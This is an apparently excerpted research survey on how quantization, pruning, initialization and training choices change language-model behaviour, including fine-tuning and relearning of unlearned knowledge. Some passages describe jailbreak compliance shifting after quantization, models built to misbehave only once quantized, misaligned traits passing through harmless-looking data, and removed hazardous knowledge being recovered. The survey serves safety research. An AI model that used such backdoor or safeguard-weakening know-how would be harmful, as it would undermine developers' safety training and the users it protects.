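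Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a clearer case in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. They trained ResNet-18 to predict ethnicity from photographs in the UTKFace dataset. As they pruned more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, labeled White (42% of the data), but fell sharply for the group labeled Others (7%), which had much lower accuracy from the start.

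Pruning can also do damage that appears only on unusual inputs. In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues measured how many weights they could remove, with retraining, before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. For ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the limit was 84.9% of the weights on ordinary test images but averaged 66.7% on images corrupted by effects such as blur or fog. With enough random noise in the pixels, the limit fell to zero, although people could still recognize the images easily. Adding corrupted images to the training data reversed much of this drop, but the limit could still be much lower for some corruptions that the network hadn't seen in training. These unseen corruptions were similar in kind to the ones used in training, so the remedy may work less well on very different inputs.

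### Flips in quantized language models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the flip rate defined above and measured it in quantized chat models. The table gives some of its results for models rounded with the bitsandbytes library and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy at 8 bits | Flip rate at 8 bits | Change in accuracy at 4 bits | Flip rate at 4 bits |
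|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 63.17% | −0.55 points | 3.32% | −0.78 points | 5.65% |
| Yi, 6 billion | 62.95% | 0.00 | 3.62% | −2.07 | 10.90% |
| Yi, 34 billion | 74.89% | +0.05 | 2.51% | −1.57 | 7.44% |

Flips were more common when the model had to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rounding the base version of the largest Llama 2 model to 8 bits lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 54.3% but flipped 14.3% of the answers.

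Many wrong answers become right because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. They tend to have a smaller *margin*, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. For the large Llama 2 chat model, the margin averaged 0.43 on questions it got wrong and 0.76 on those it got right, so rounding to 4 bits changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. As shares of all the questions, 4.9% were wrong answers that changed and 3.2% were right answers that became wrong. Only one of the three options a wrong answer could change to was correct, but about half of the changed wrong answers landed on it, which almost canceled the losses.

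Many flips are therefore close calls, and a high flip rate doesn't prove that a model has lost a skill. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning. They also used GPT-4 to score the models' conversations. The large Llama 2 model scored lower after rounding to 4 bits (7.02 out of 10, compared with 7.43), but the differences for the smaller models were inconsistent.

Compression can also change a model's confidence without changing its answers. If the probabilities of two options move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the answer stays the same, but a model that was right 90% of the time when it assigned a probability of 0.9 is now underconfident. *TempQuant* (2026) illustrates this case and shows that sharpening the probabilities brings them closer to the original ones. But if rounding has changed the order of the options, sharpening makes the model more confident in the wrong one.

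Other losses depend on the language or the length of the input. Kelly Marchisio and co-workers reported in 2024 that quantization reduced performance most in languages with non-Latin scripts, and that automatic tests understated the loss that human raters noticed. In 2025, Anmol Mekala and co-workers tested models on very long inputs. Rounding to 8 bits reduced accuracy only slightly, while 4-bit methods sometimes caused large losses, and a method that barely affected one large model badly damaged another.

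### Safety behavior after rounding

A chat model's refusals are another kind of behavior that an accuracy test can miss. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found two significant changes at 4 bits, in opposite directions:

- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.
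- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful replies. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the share it continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, according to an automatic judge. Kaya's own blind labels gave a larger but much less certain increase of 19 points.

At 8 bits, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly because, as with accuracy, changes in opposite directions canceled out. If a model refuses a single prompt before rounding and answers it afterward, that is therefore poor evidence that rounding weakened its safety training.

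Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Adding Gaussian noise, or the real rounding errors in shuffled order, shifted the models by up to several points in either direction but by almost nothing on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated change in behavior, and scaling the errors scaled the change roughly in proportion. The shift therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model.

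The experiment covers three small models, but its result may explain why earlier audits disagree. Kaya cites one audit of 66 quantized models that found no method consistently safest. Another found changes in refusal of up to 57 points with some methods, but no more than 3 points with Q4_K_M. (Quantization can also restore knowledge that developers tried to remove, a problem taken up later with relearning.)

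### What makes an answer fragile?

Small margins are the best-supported explanation for why compression changes some answers and not others. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 language models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. For small disturbances,

share of tokens changed ≈ ½ · d · m

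Here m is the average size of the shift in margins, now measured as a difference of log-probabilities, and d is the density of margins near zero. Suppose 2% of tokens have a margin below 0.1, so that d is 0.2, and compression moves every margin by 0.1. Only those 2% can change, and about half of their margins move toward zero, so about 1% of tokens change.

Felicio compared nine kinds of disturbance, including quantization, pruning and Gaussian weight noise. When the model, the text and the overall change in the output probabilities were the same, all nine changed nearly the same number of tokens. This is compatible with Kaya's result, because the number of changed decisions may depend mostly on how much the outputs change, while the direction of a change in behavior, such as more or fewer refusals, may depend on the particular errors.

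For unequal damage across groups, Tran and colleagues proposed an explanation based on gradients and curvature. If pruning moves the weights by a distance s, the average loss for group a rises by at most about

‖g_a‖·s + ½·λ_a·s²

Here g_a is the gradient of the group's loss and λ_a is the largest curvature of that loss in any direction. Small groups tend to have large gradients because training stops where the gradients of all the examples cancel. If one group has 90 examples and another has 10, the smaller group's average gradient must be nine times as large. Curvature tends to be high for examples near the decision boundary. In a two-class network, part of the bound on curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

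The formula gives an upper limit, so a group with a high limit may not be harmed much. In the experiments, large gradients, high curvature and low accuracy also occurred together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Training the network to equalize the groups' losses, both before and after pruning, narrowed the gaps between groups. In a small network with 90% of its weights removed, the gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 13.4 to 7.3 percentage points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 48.4%.

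A third possible cause is dependence on a few large weights. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight could destroy a language model's ability to write coherent text. Magnitude pruning would keep such a large weight, but rounding works poorly with outliers.

Only some of these causes can differ between networks that compute the same function. Margins depend only on the outputs, so exactly equivalent networks have the same margins and the same d. Rescaling can change gradient length, curvature, the size of the largest weight, and m, the distance that a given compression method moves the margins. The two versions of MobileNetV2 described earlier had identical margins before rounding, but afterward accuracy collapsed in one and fell by less than two points in the other.

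### Do equally accurate models suffer equal damage?

Most of these studies compare a model with its own compressed copy. That shows what the copy lost, but not whether another model with the same accuracy would have lost as much. Finding out would require training several networks of one architecture to the same accuracy, compressing them in the same way and comparing the damage. None of the studies above reports this comparison for individual networks, though a few come close.

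Compression can damage models with similar accuracy by different amounts. The Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights and the Yi model with 6 billion had almost the same MMLU accuracy, but at 4 bits their flip rates were 5.65% and 10.90%. However, the models differ more than tenfold in size, and the difference in flip rates was partly visible in their outputs, because Yi's margins were smaller on average.

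Liebenwein and colleagues found a similar contrast between two image networks, VGG16 and WRN16-8. Both tolerated the removal of 98% of their weights when tested on ordinary images, but on corrupted images the limit was 80.9% for VGG16 and 95.7% for WRN16-8. The architectures differ here too, and tolerating the same amount of pruning doesn't mean the networks were equally accurate.

The models that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained at different learning rates are a closer match because they shared an architecture, but their scores were also only roughly equal. Deliberate attacks show how much quantization can change a model's behavior. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized.

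Testing exactly equivalent networks would remove this uncertainty. An experimenter could rotate a chat model's residual stream in several random ways, round each version to 4 bits and count its refusals. Each version would have a different pattern of rounding errors, the factor that mattered in Kaya's experiment, so some might refuse more than the original and others less. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test for reasoning accuracy, rounding the activations as well as the weights, and found the 13-point spread reported earlier.

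## Do networks that behave alike fine-tune alike?

Engineers who fine-tune language models with LoRA often choose, without noticing, between two starting points that compute exactly the same function. The choice affects how the model trains.

### Two ways to start an adapter

LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to each frozen weight matrix W, which becomes

W + (α/r)·BA

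A turns the layer's input into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. Engineers call the pair an adapter. Here α is a constant, and the rank r is typically between 4 and 64, while the layer's input has thousands of coordinates.

Fine-tuning should begin from the pretrained model, so BA must start at zero. Either A or B has to be nonzero, because if both are zero, neither ever receives a gradient. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) compared the usual choice, a random A with B at zero, with the reverse. The adapter is in effect a small layer of r hidden units, whose outgoing weights all start at zero in the usual choice and whose incoming weights all start at zero in the reverse.

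The first gradient step already separates the two. Let z be the layer's input and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Then

∂L/∂B = (α/r)·g(Az)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = (α/r)·(Bᵀg)zᵀ

If B is zero, the gradient of A vanishes and only B moves. If A is zero, only A moves. After one step of gradient descent of size η, the layer's output on another input z′ has changed by

- −η(α/r)²·(Az·Az′)·g if A started random
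- −η(α/r)²·(z·z′)·BBᵀg if B started random

With a random A, the output moves in exactly the direction that lowers the loss, but the effect on other inputs depends only on the r random features that A computes. With a random B, the effect depends on all the coordinates of the input, but the output can move only in the r directions that B provides.

A layer with two inputs, two outputs and rank 1 shows the difference. The training input is (1, 1), the step size is 0.1, and α = 1. Both outputs should rise, so g = (−1, −1).

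| | A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) | A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the outputs for the training input (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Change in the outputs for the input (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

The largest stable learning rate also differs between the two starts. Az is a sum over the n coordinates of the input. With an optimizer such as Adam, which moves each weight by about η, a step can change that sum by about ηn. If B started random, its entries are already of ordinary size, so the output also changes by about ηn, and η has to shrink like 1/n as the layer gets wider. If B started at zero, its entries are only about η after a few steps, so the output changes by about η²n, and η needs to shrink only like 1/√n. Quadrupling the width halves the largest stable learning rate for the usual start and quarters it for the reverse. However, near the usual start's largest stable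 rate, Az grows with the width, which can cause numerical trouble.

Hayou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the best learning rate for each start, accuracy was 90.69% with a random A (learning rate 0.00008) and 89.47% with a random B (0.00001). On an easier task, both starts had the same best learning rate, and the usual start, random A, was still more accurate. Its advantage was slight with a 7-billion-weight Llama model trained on a broad set of instructions.

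These differences are small, but the comparison is well controlled because the architecture, optimizer and initial function are the same, and tuning the learning rate separately did not remove the gap. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) recommends starting both matrices with random values, which makes training less sensitive to a learning rate that is too small. This adds noise to the pretrained weights, so the network is no longer exactly equivalent to the pretrained one at the start, and the method relies on fine-tuning to correct the error.

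### Rescaling until fine-tuning fails

Much larger changes of scale can stop fine-tuning from working. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, looked for a way to release a model that people could run but not easily retrain for harmful purposes. Their method, SpecDef, changes a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. It multiplies the 25 largest singular values of a chosen matrix by a constant and inserts a new linear layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. SpecDef therefore rescales directions instead of single units. It needs the extra layer because, unlike with ReLU, scaling the input to most language models' activation functions does not scale the output by the same factor.

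In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the weights (2, 2) and (2000, 0.002) both give a slope of 4. Suppose fine-tuning aims for a slope of 5. A first Adam step that adds 0.001 to each weight raises the slope by about 0.004 from (2, 2), but by about 2 from (2000, 0.002), which overshoots the target. Training from the second setting therefore needs a far smaller step. Rosati and colleagues aim to make the usable step size so small that updates no longer have any numerical effect.

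They applied the method to five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With multipliers from 1,000 to 1 billion, accuracy on five benchmarks changed by at most about one point, and perplexity by at most 0.02. They then fine-tuned the model at five learning rates, with three random seeds each, and counted a run as divergent if its perplexity doubled. In one test, they trained on data that would otherwise have restored knowledge removed by an earlier procedure (discussed in the next section), and every run diverged at multipliers of 2,500 and above. In the other, they trained on harmful conversations. With a multiplier of 1,000, at least one of the three seeds diverged at every learning rate, but all of them diverged only once the multiplier reached 1 million. At smaller multipliers, training sometimes sped up before it became unstable, just as the unbalanced pair (8, 0.5) learned faster than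 (2, 2) with a small step.

In exact arithmetic, the modified model computes the same function as the original. But Rosati and colleagues compared benchmark scores, not individual outputs, and rounding errors can matter with factors this large. The modified model also has a different architecture, with extra layers. Rosati and colleagues proved that someone who knows about the modification can undo its effect with computation that grows linearly with model size. Still, the modified model passes the same tests as before and responds very differently to further training.

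### Equal loss, different transfer

Rescaling a model by a factor of a million is a deliberate change. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training produces differences that matter, because separately trained networks rarely compute the same function. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, came close to comparing networks that do by using artificial text. They generated it from random grammars, from hidden Markov models (which produce each token from a hidden state that changes at random) and from an existing language model restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They could compute the true probability of a missing token in this text, and therefore the lowest loss any network could reach.

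They trained networks to fill in missing tokens until the loss was close to that minimum, then tested them on a second task. They found three ways to get different results at nearly the same pretraining loss:

- Training for longer after the loss had stopped improving. Accuracy on the second task rose by 1.6 points for one grammar task and 4.0 points for a hidden Markov task.
- Using a larger network, which improved accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three kinds of text.
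- Adding a second training objective meant to spoil later learning without raising the loss.

The table compares the last of these with ordinary training in networks of 235 million weights. The tasks were to identify grammatical categories at two positions in a sentence's structure.

| | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later learning | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
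| True probabilities, used in place of a network's hidden activities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Equal loss is usually weak evidence that two networks' individual outputs agree, but it is stronger evidence here because both losses were close to the minimum of 3.196. The amount by which a network's loss exceeds that minimum measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. For an excess of 0.01, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits the average error in the probability of any set of tokens to about 7 percentage points. Both networks' probabilities were therefore close to the true ones, and so to each other, on text of this kind. This is a closer match than equal score, but it falls short of equivalence on tested inputs.

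The accuracies in the table come from linear probes, which train a new output layer and leave the rest of the network frozen. Probes therefore measure what can easily be read from the hidden activities, not how the weights respond to being changed. Liu and colleagues report that the phenomenon also appears with full fine-tuning. The last row, for which they built no network, shows that perfect predictions can be a worse basis for the new task than the hidden layers of a network whose predictions are slightly imperfect.

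Among networks with the same loss, the flatter ones did better. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by summing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, with a smaller sum meaning a flatter network. For f(x) = abx with half the squared error as the loss, at x = 1 and a perfect fit, this sum equals the tangent kernel, a² + b², so (2, 2) is flatter than (8, 0.5). On a third grammar task, the ordinarily trained network had a sum of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the spoiled network.

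They also proved that, under certain conditions, SGD noise slowly moves a network toward flatter solutions after it has reached the lowest loss. Even a perfect language model can't predict every token, so its gradients keep fluctuating. The same effect reduces the imbalance between a and b when training examples conflict. It would explain why extra training helped after the loss had stopped falling. But flatness alone can't explain the better probes. Rescaling the last hidden layer of a ReLU network changes this measure of flatness, but a new output layer can compensate exactly.

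The experiments depend on simplified data. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching the lowest possible loss on it is computationally infeasible. Two networks with the same loss on real text may make different errors.

### When more pretraining hurts

Longer training can make a language model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterward, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not see it in OLMo models with 7 billion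 weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of data. To remove that confounder, Springer and colleagues trained small models (15 to 90 million weights) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in each run. Adding Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the problem on some tasks but not on others, because a smaller rate protects old abilities but also limits what the model can learn.

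A linear network with two layers explains how this could happen. Such a network learns the features of its task in order of strength. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but it also adds weights for noise to disturb. With d units in each layer and noise of variance γ², those weights raise the expected error by 2dγ²σ. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ)·σ

Suppose d is 100 and γ is 0.1, so that 2dγ² is 2. A feature of strength 3 lowers the error by 9 but adds 6 under noise, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 1 but adds 2 under noise, so it is not. As the network learns more features, its error without noise keeps falling, but past a certain point its error with noise rises.

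The weights in this model stay balanced throughout, so the added sensitivity comes from what the network has learned rather than from a poor encoding of it. The sum of the feature strengths, a function-based measure, would predict this sensitivity. Springer and colleagues compared checkpoints that computed different functions, and the longer-trained ones started with better scores. They showed that a better score can go with a worse response to change, which is a different claim from the one Liu and colleagues tested.

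The role of training data in overtraining is also less certain than the name suggests. The controlled runs used a cosine learning-rate schedule, and in experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, such a schedule accounted for much of the apparent effect of data on quantization error. The schedule may also contribute to overtraining.

### Choosing a model for what comes next

Two studies from 2026 varied the pretraining settings. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights. For some models, they kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, and for others they lowered it in one of several common ways. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same instructions, searching for the best learning rate for each. The table shows the constant-rate result minus the best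 falling-rate result.

| | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (lower is better) | +0.071 | +0.127 |
| Average benchmark score before fine-tuning | −1.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Average benchmark score after fine-tuning | +0.3 points | +1.1 points |

The order reversed in both cases, and again when they added another stage of pretraining and when they trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens. Across all six comparisons, the constant learning rate did better by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Lowering the rate also made the loss two to three times as sharp, measured by the sum of second derivatives that Liu and colleagues used. Sharper models tended to do worse after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), though there were few models and sharpness did not vary independently of the schedule. This fits the pattern that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found with rounding.

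Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the strength of weight decay instead. Plasticity is a model's capacity to learn something new, which they measured by its performance on a task after fine-tuning on that task. For a 1-billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual strength of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609. Strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In other groups, models with similar pretraining losses also performed differently after fine-tuning. Models with lower losses still tended to do better overall, and each group contained at most ten models.

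Stronger weight decay favors balanced weights, but Han and colleagues' measurements suggest that it also changes the function a network computes, so the improvement may not come only from a better encoding of the same function. In one model, a decay strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank (the number of independent directions used) of the product of the query and key matrices. Inserting an invertible matrix between queries and keys can't change that product, so attention heads whose products differ in rank are not equivalent copies. The models trained with stronger decay also overfitted their training data less.

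Neither study compared models with matched outputs. Yano and colleagues did not match scores either, since their constant-rate models scored lower before fine-tuning, and only some of Han and colleagues' pairs had similar loss. Neither study can therefore show that the reversal comes from how the weights encode the function. That limitation hardly matters to someone choosing a model to fine-tune, because the ranking before fine-tuning was a poor guide to the ranking after it.

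### Traits that pass between related models

The effect of training data can also depend on which model produced it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data contained no references to owls. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way through data that looked harmless. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model, so the same numbers could change one student and not another.

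The tangent kernel suggests why shared weights would matter. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ + δ, where θ is the student's starting point and δ is small. On an input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)δ, where J is the Jacobian. A gradient step that reduces this difference, with half the squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ. The inner product of this change with δ is

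η‖J(x)δ‖²

which is never negative. To first order, imitating the teacher on any input at all can't move the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. A student with unrelated weights has no such guarantee. The argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its preference from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

Students that compute exactly the same function could also respond differently. For example, suppose a linear network has one input, two hidden units and two outputs, one for numbers and one for owls. Both outputs are 2 when the input is 1. In the first version, one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and feeds both outputs with weights of 1, while the other hidden unit has only zero weights. In the second version, each output has its own hidden unit, with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. Raising the shared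 incoming weight in the first version to 2.1 creates a teacher that gives 2.1 on both outputs for the same input.

Suppose we now train each version for one step of size 0.1 to match only the teacher's number output. In the first version, the shared incoming weight rises to 2.01, which raises the owl output to 2.01. In the second version, the owl output stays at 2. The two students computed the same function before this step and were trained on the same data, but only the first started to pick up the trait.

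The experiments with language models did not isolate this effect. Students built on different base models differ in their functions as well as their weights, and Cloud and colleagues did not match their outputs or scores. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, the mechanism remains unclear and the traits tested were simple. The role of the fine-tuning method is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, one such method. Its background section notes that the effect was reliable in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose how it trains them.

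Reordering a student's hidden units changes its list of weights but not its function. The reordered copy trains identically under SGD or Adam, so it should acquire the trait just as strongly. A copy whose weights are rescaled without changing its function may not. If it learned the trait more weakly than the original student from the same data, the difference would have to come from how the weights encode the function, because both students started with the same function.

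## Can removed knowledge return faster in one model than another?

Developers sometimes want to remove something a model has learned, such as private data, copyrighted text or facts that could help someone build a weapon. *Unlearning* trains the model further so that it stops showing this knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Developers can instead remove the relevant text from the training data and train a new model from the beginning, which takes far more computation. Either method can produce a model that fails every question on the unwanted subject, but the resulting models often differ in *relearning speed*, the number of training steps or examples they need to learn the missing knowledge.

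An unlearned model's outputs can look different from those of an ignorant one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and then tried to remove the Korean. One common method, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text and well on the rest, raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1 and on English only from 4.9 to 5.1. Guessing evenly over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model was much worse at Korean than random guessing. To find out whether the unlearned model's history matters, we need to compare it with an ignorant model that gives the same outputs.

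### Matching the outputs of an ignorant model

Lee and colleagues built this comparison from two models with 100 million weights each. The reference model had trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The *oracle* had the same architecture but had trained only on the English. They used distillation to train two students, which means the students learned to imitate the oracle's output probabilities, here on both languages. The students differed only in their starting weights.

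| Model | Starting weights | Earlier training on Korean | Relearning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | None | Slow |
| Random-start student | Random | None | Slow, close to the oracle's |
| Reference-start student | The reference model's | A billion tokens | Fast |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of disagreement that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, fell close to zero for both students. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the reference model's Korean training data. They tried ten learning rates and compared the models at whichever rate restored the most Korean by each step. The reference-start student regained Korean much faster than the other two, and was also faster at each learning rate. The same thing happened in a test with larger models that kept addition and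 subtraction but lost multiplication and division.

The models' outputs agreed closely on the kinds of text that mattered, so they were nearly equivalent on the tested inputs. A small average divergence can still hide differences on rare tokens. But the random-start student had the same teacher and imitation data, and it relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The difference in relearning speed therefore most likely comes from what the reference model's training left in the weights.

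This is possible because the models can have different tangent kernels. The tangent kernel describes how a gradient step changes a model's outputs. On a given piece of Korean text, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs depends only on the outputs and the correct tokens, so it is nearly the same for all three models. If a small gradient step moves the outputs much further in one model than in another, the difference has to come from the kernel.

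A simple example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x₁, x₂) = c(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where the missing skill is to output 1 for the input (0, 1). Network S had this skill until unlearning set c to zero and left w = (0, 1). Network N never had it, and has w = (1, 0.1) and c = 0. Both networks output zero on every input, so they compute the same function. We train both on the missing example, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5.

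| | Network S | Network N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 0 | 0 |
| Output after one step | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Steps until the output passes 0.9 | 3 | 9 |

Network S only has to reconnect a feature that it already computes. Network N has to build the feature as well.

### Copying behavior into fresh weights

Developers who want a model to unlearn something don't have an oracle to imitate, because they hope to avoid the expense of training one. Lee and colleagues therefore tried ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They used three methods to remove either Korean or multiplication and division, then trained a randomly initialized student to imitate each unlearned model.

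The students relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A student's resistance to relearning depended on how well its teacher had been unlearned. In the arithmetic test, one method left 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, while another left 80% and 1.3%. The second method's student resisted relearning better.

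Lee and colleagues also tested what happens between keeping the old weights and starting again. They damaged the unlearned model's weights θ by mixing in random ones, N:

(1 − α)θ + αβN

Here α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the size of the random part. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one until it regained at least 95% of its performance on the abilities they wanted to keep, or until it had gone through the data once. As α rose, relearning became slower and the repair took more computation. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation.

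This graded effect supports the view that relearning speed depends on what remains of the old weights. The outputs matched less closely than in the oracle experiment, though, since 95% of the performance is closer to equal score than to equivalence on tested inputs. Shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) also worked, even though shrinking preserves their pattern. This may be because shorter weight vectors before a normalization layer change direction faster in later training, so the repair overwrites more of the old weights.

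The method again slowed relearning on a more realistic task, removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. However, it lowered the average score on MMLU by 4.88%, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015% of the size of its original training set.

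### A lower score can go with faster relearning

In the largest test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents without measurably harming unrelated abilities. They measured the models' remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test on biology facts that stand in for hazardous knowledge.

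One of these filtered models appears in a table by Rosati and colleagues, who counted how many fine-tuning steps it took various models to pass 60% on the same test. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the averages over three runs were:

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, unlearned with a method called ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1, without unlearning | 48.2% | 10 |
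| Deep Ignorance, strictly filtered | 40.8% | 126 |

The unlearned model gained about 40 points in 20 steps, while the filtered model needed 120 steps to gain about 20. The unlearned model would have ranked as the safer of the two by initial score.

However, the two models differ in architecture as well as in how they came to lack the knowledge, and Llama trained on far more text. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model hardly learned with learning rates below 0.00001, so Deep Ignorance models may be slow to learn anything under these conditions. The table has no result for the unfiltered model, which would be the natural control.

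The starting scores are also poor measures of knowledge. Random guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model scored below chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so a model could score 40.8% with no knowledge of the subject. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that different starting scores could confound the comparison.

Comparing the other unlearned versions of Llama in the table avoids the problem of different base models. Nine unlearning methods left scores between 20.4% and 33.7%, and relearning took between 20 and 66 steps, with no clear relation between starting score and number of steps. The version with the highest starting score took 30 steps, while one that started at 29.0% took 66.

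O'Brien and colleagues also applied *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activations on unwanted topics, to the unfiltered version of their own base model. Circuit breaking gave a lower score than filtering on a set of WMDP-Bio questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. Yet the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. So the pattern in Rosati and colleagues' table also occurs when the architecture and most of the training data are the same. The two groups used different learning rates and sets of questions, which may be why the filtered model stopped resisting so much sooner in Rosati and colleagues' test.

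Filtering removes knowledge from the weights, but the model can still use facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered the biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted a combination of fine-tuning and supplied passages.

### How quickly an ignorant model can learn

A model that never trained on a skill may still learn it quickly, because its other training prepares it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without rewarding them for predicting a reply to check. When they restored this part of the training, the models learned to escape from check with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3–8% if we count the steps used to restart the optimizer. The models needed fewer tokens as they became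 better at the rest of chess. A language model with 7 billion weights regained Rust, a programming language that had been almost absent from its training text, in the same way.

Fast learning alone therefore doesn't show that a model once had a skill. Comparing the model with one that never had the skill, such as the oracle in the Korean experiment, is more informative.

### Recovery without the missing facts

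Fine-tuning on the facts that a developer tried to remove may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by splitting the unwanted facts into two independent groups. For example, learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. Deeb and Roger removed both groups from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, retrained it on one, and tested it on the other.

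For facts learned in the original training, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. The retraining data didn't contain the answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

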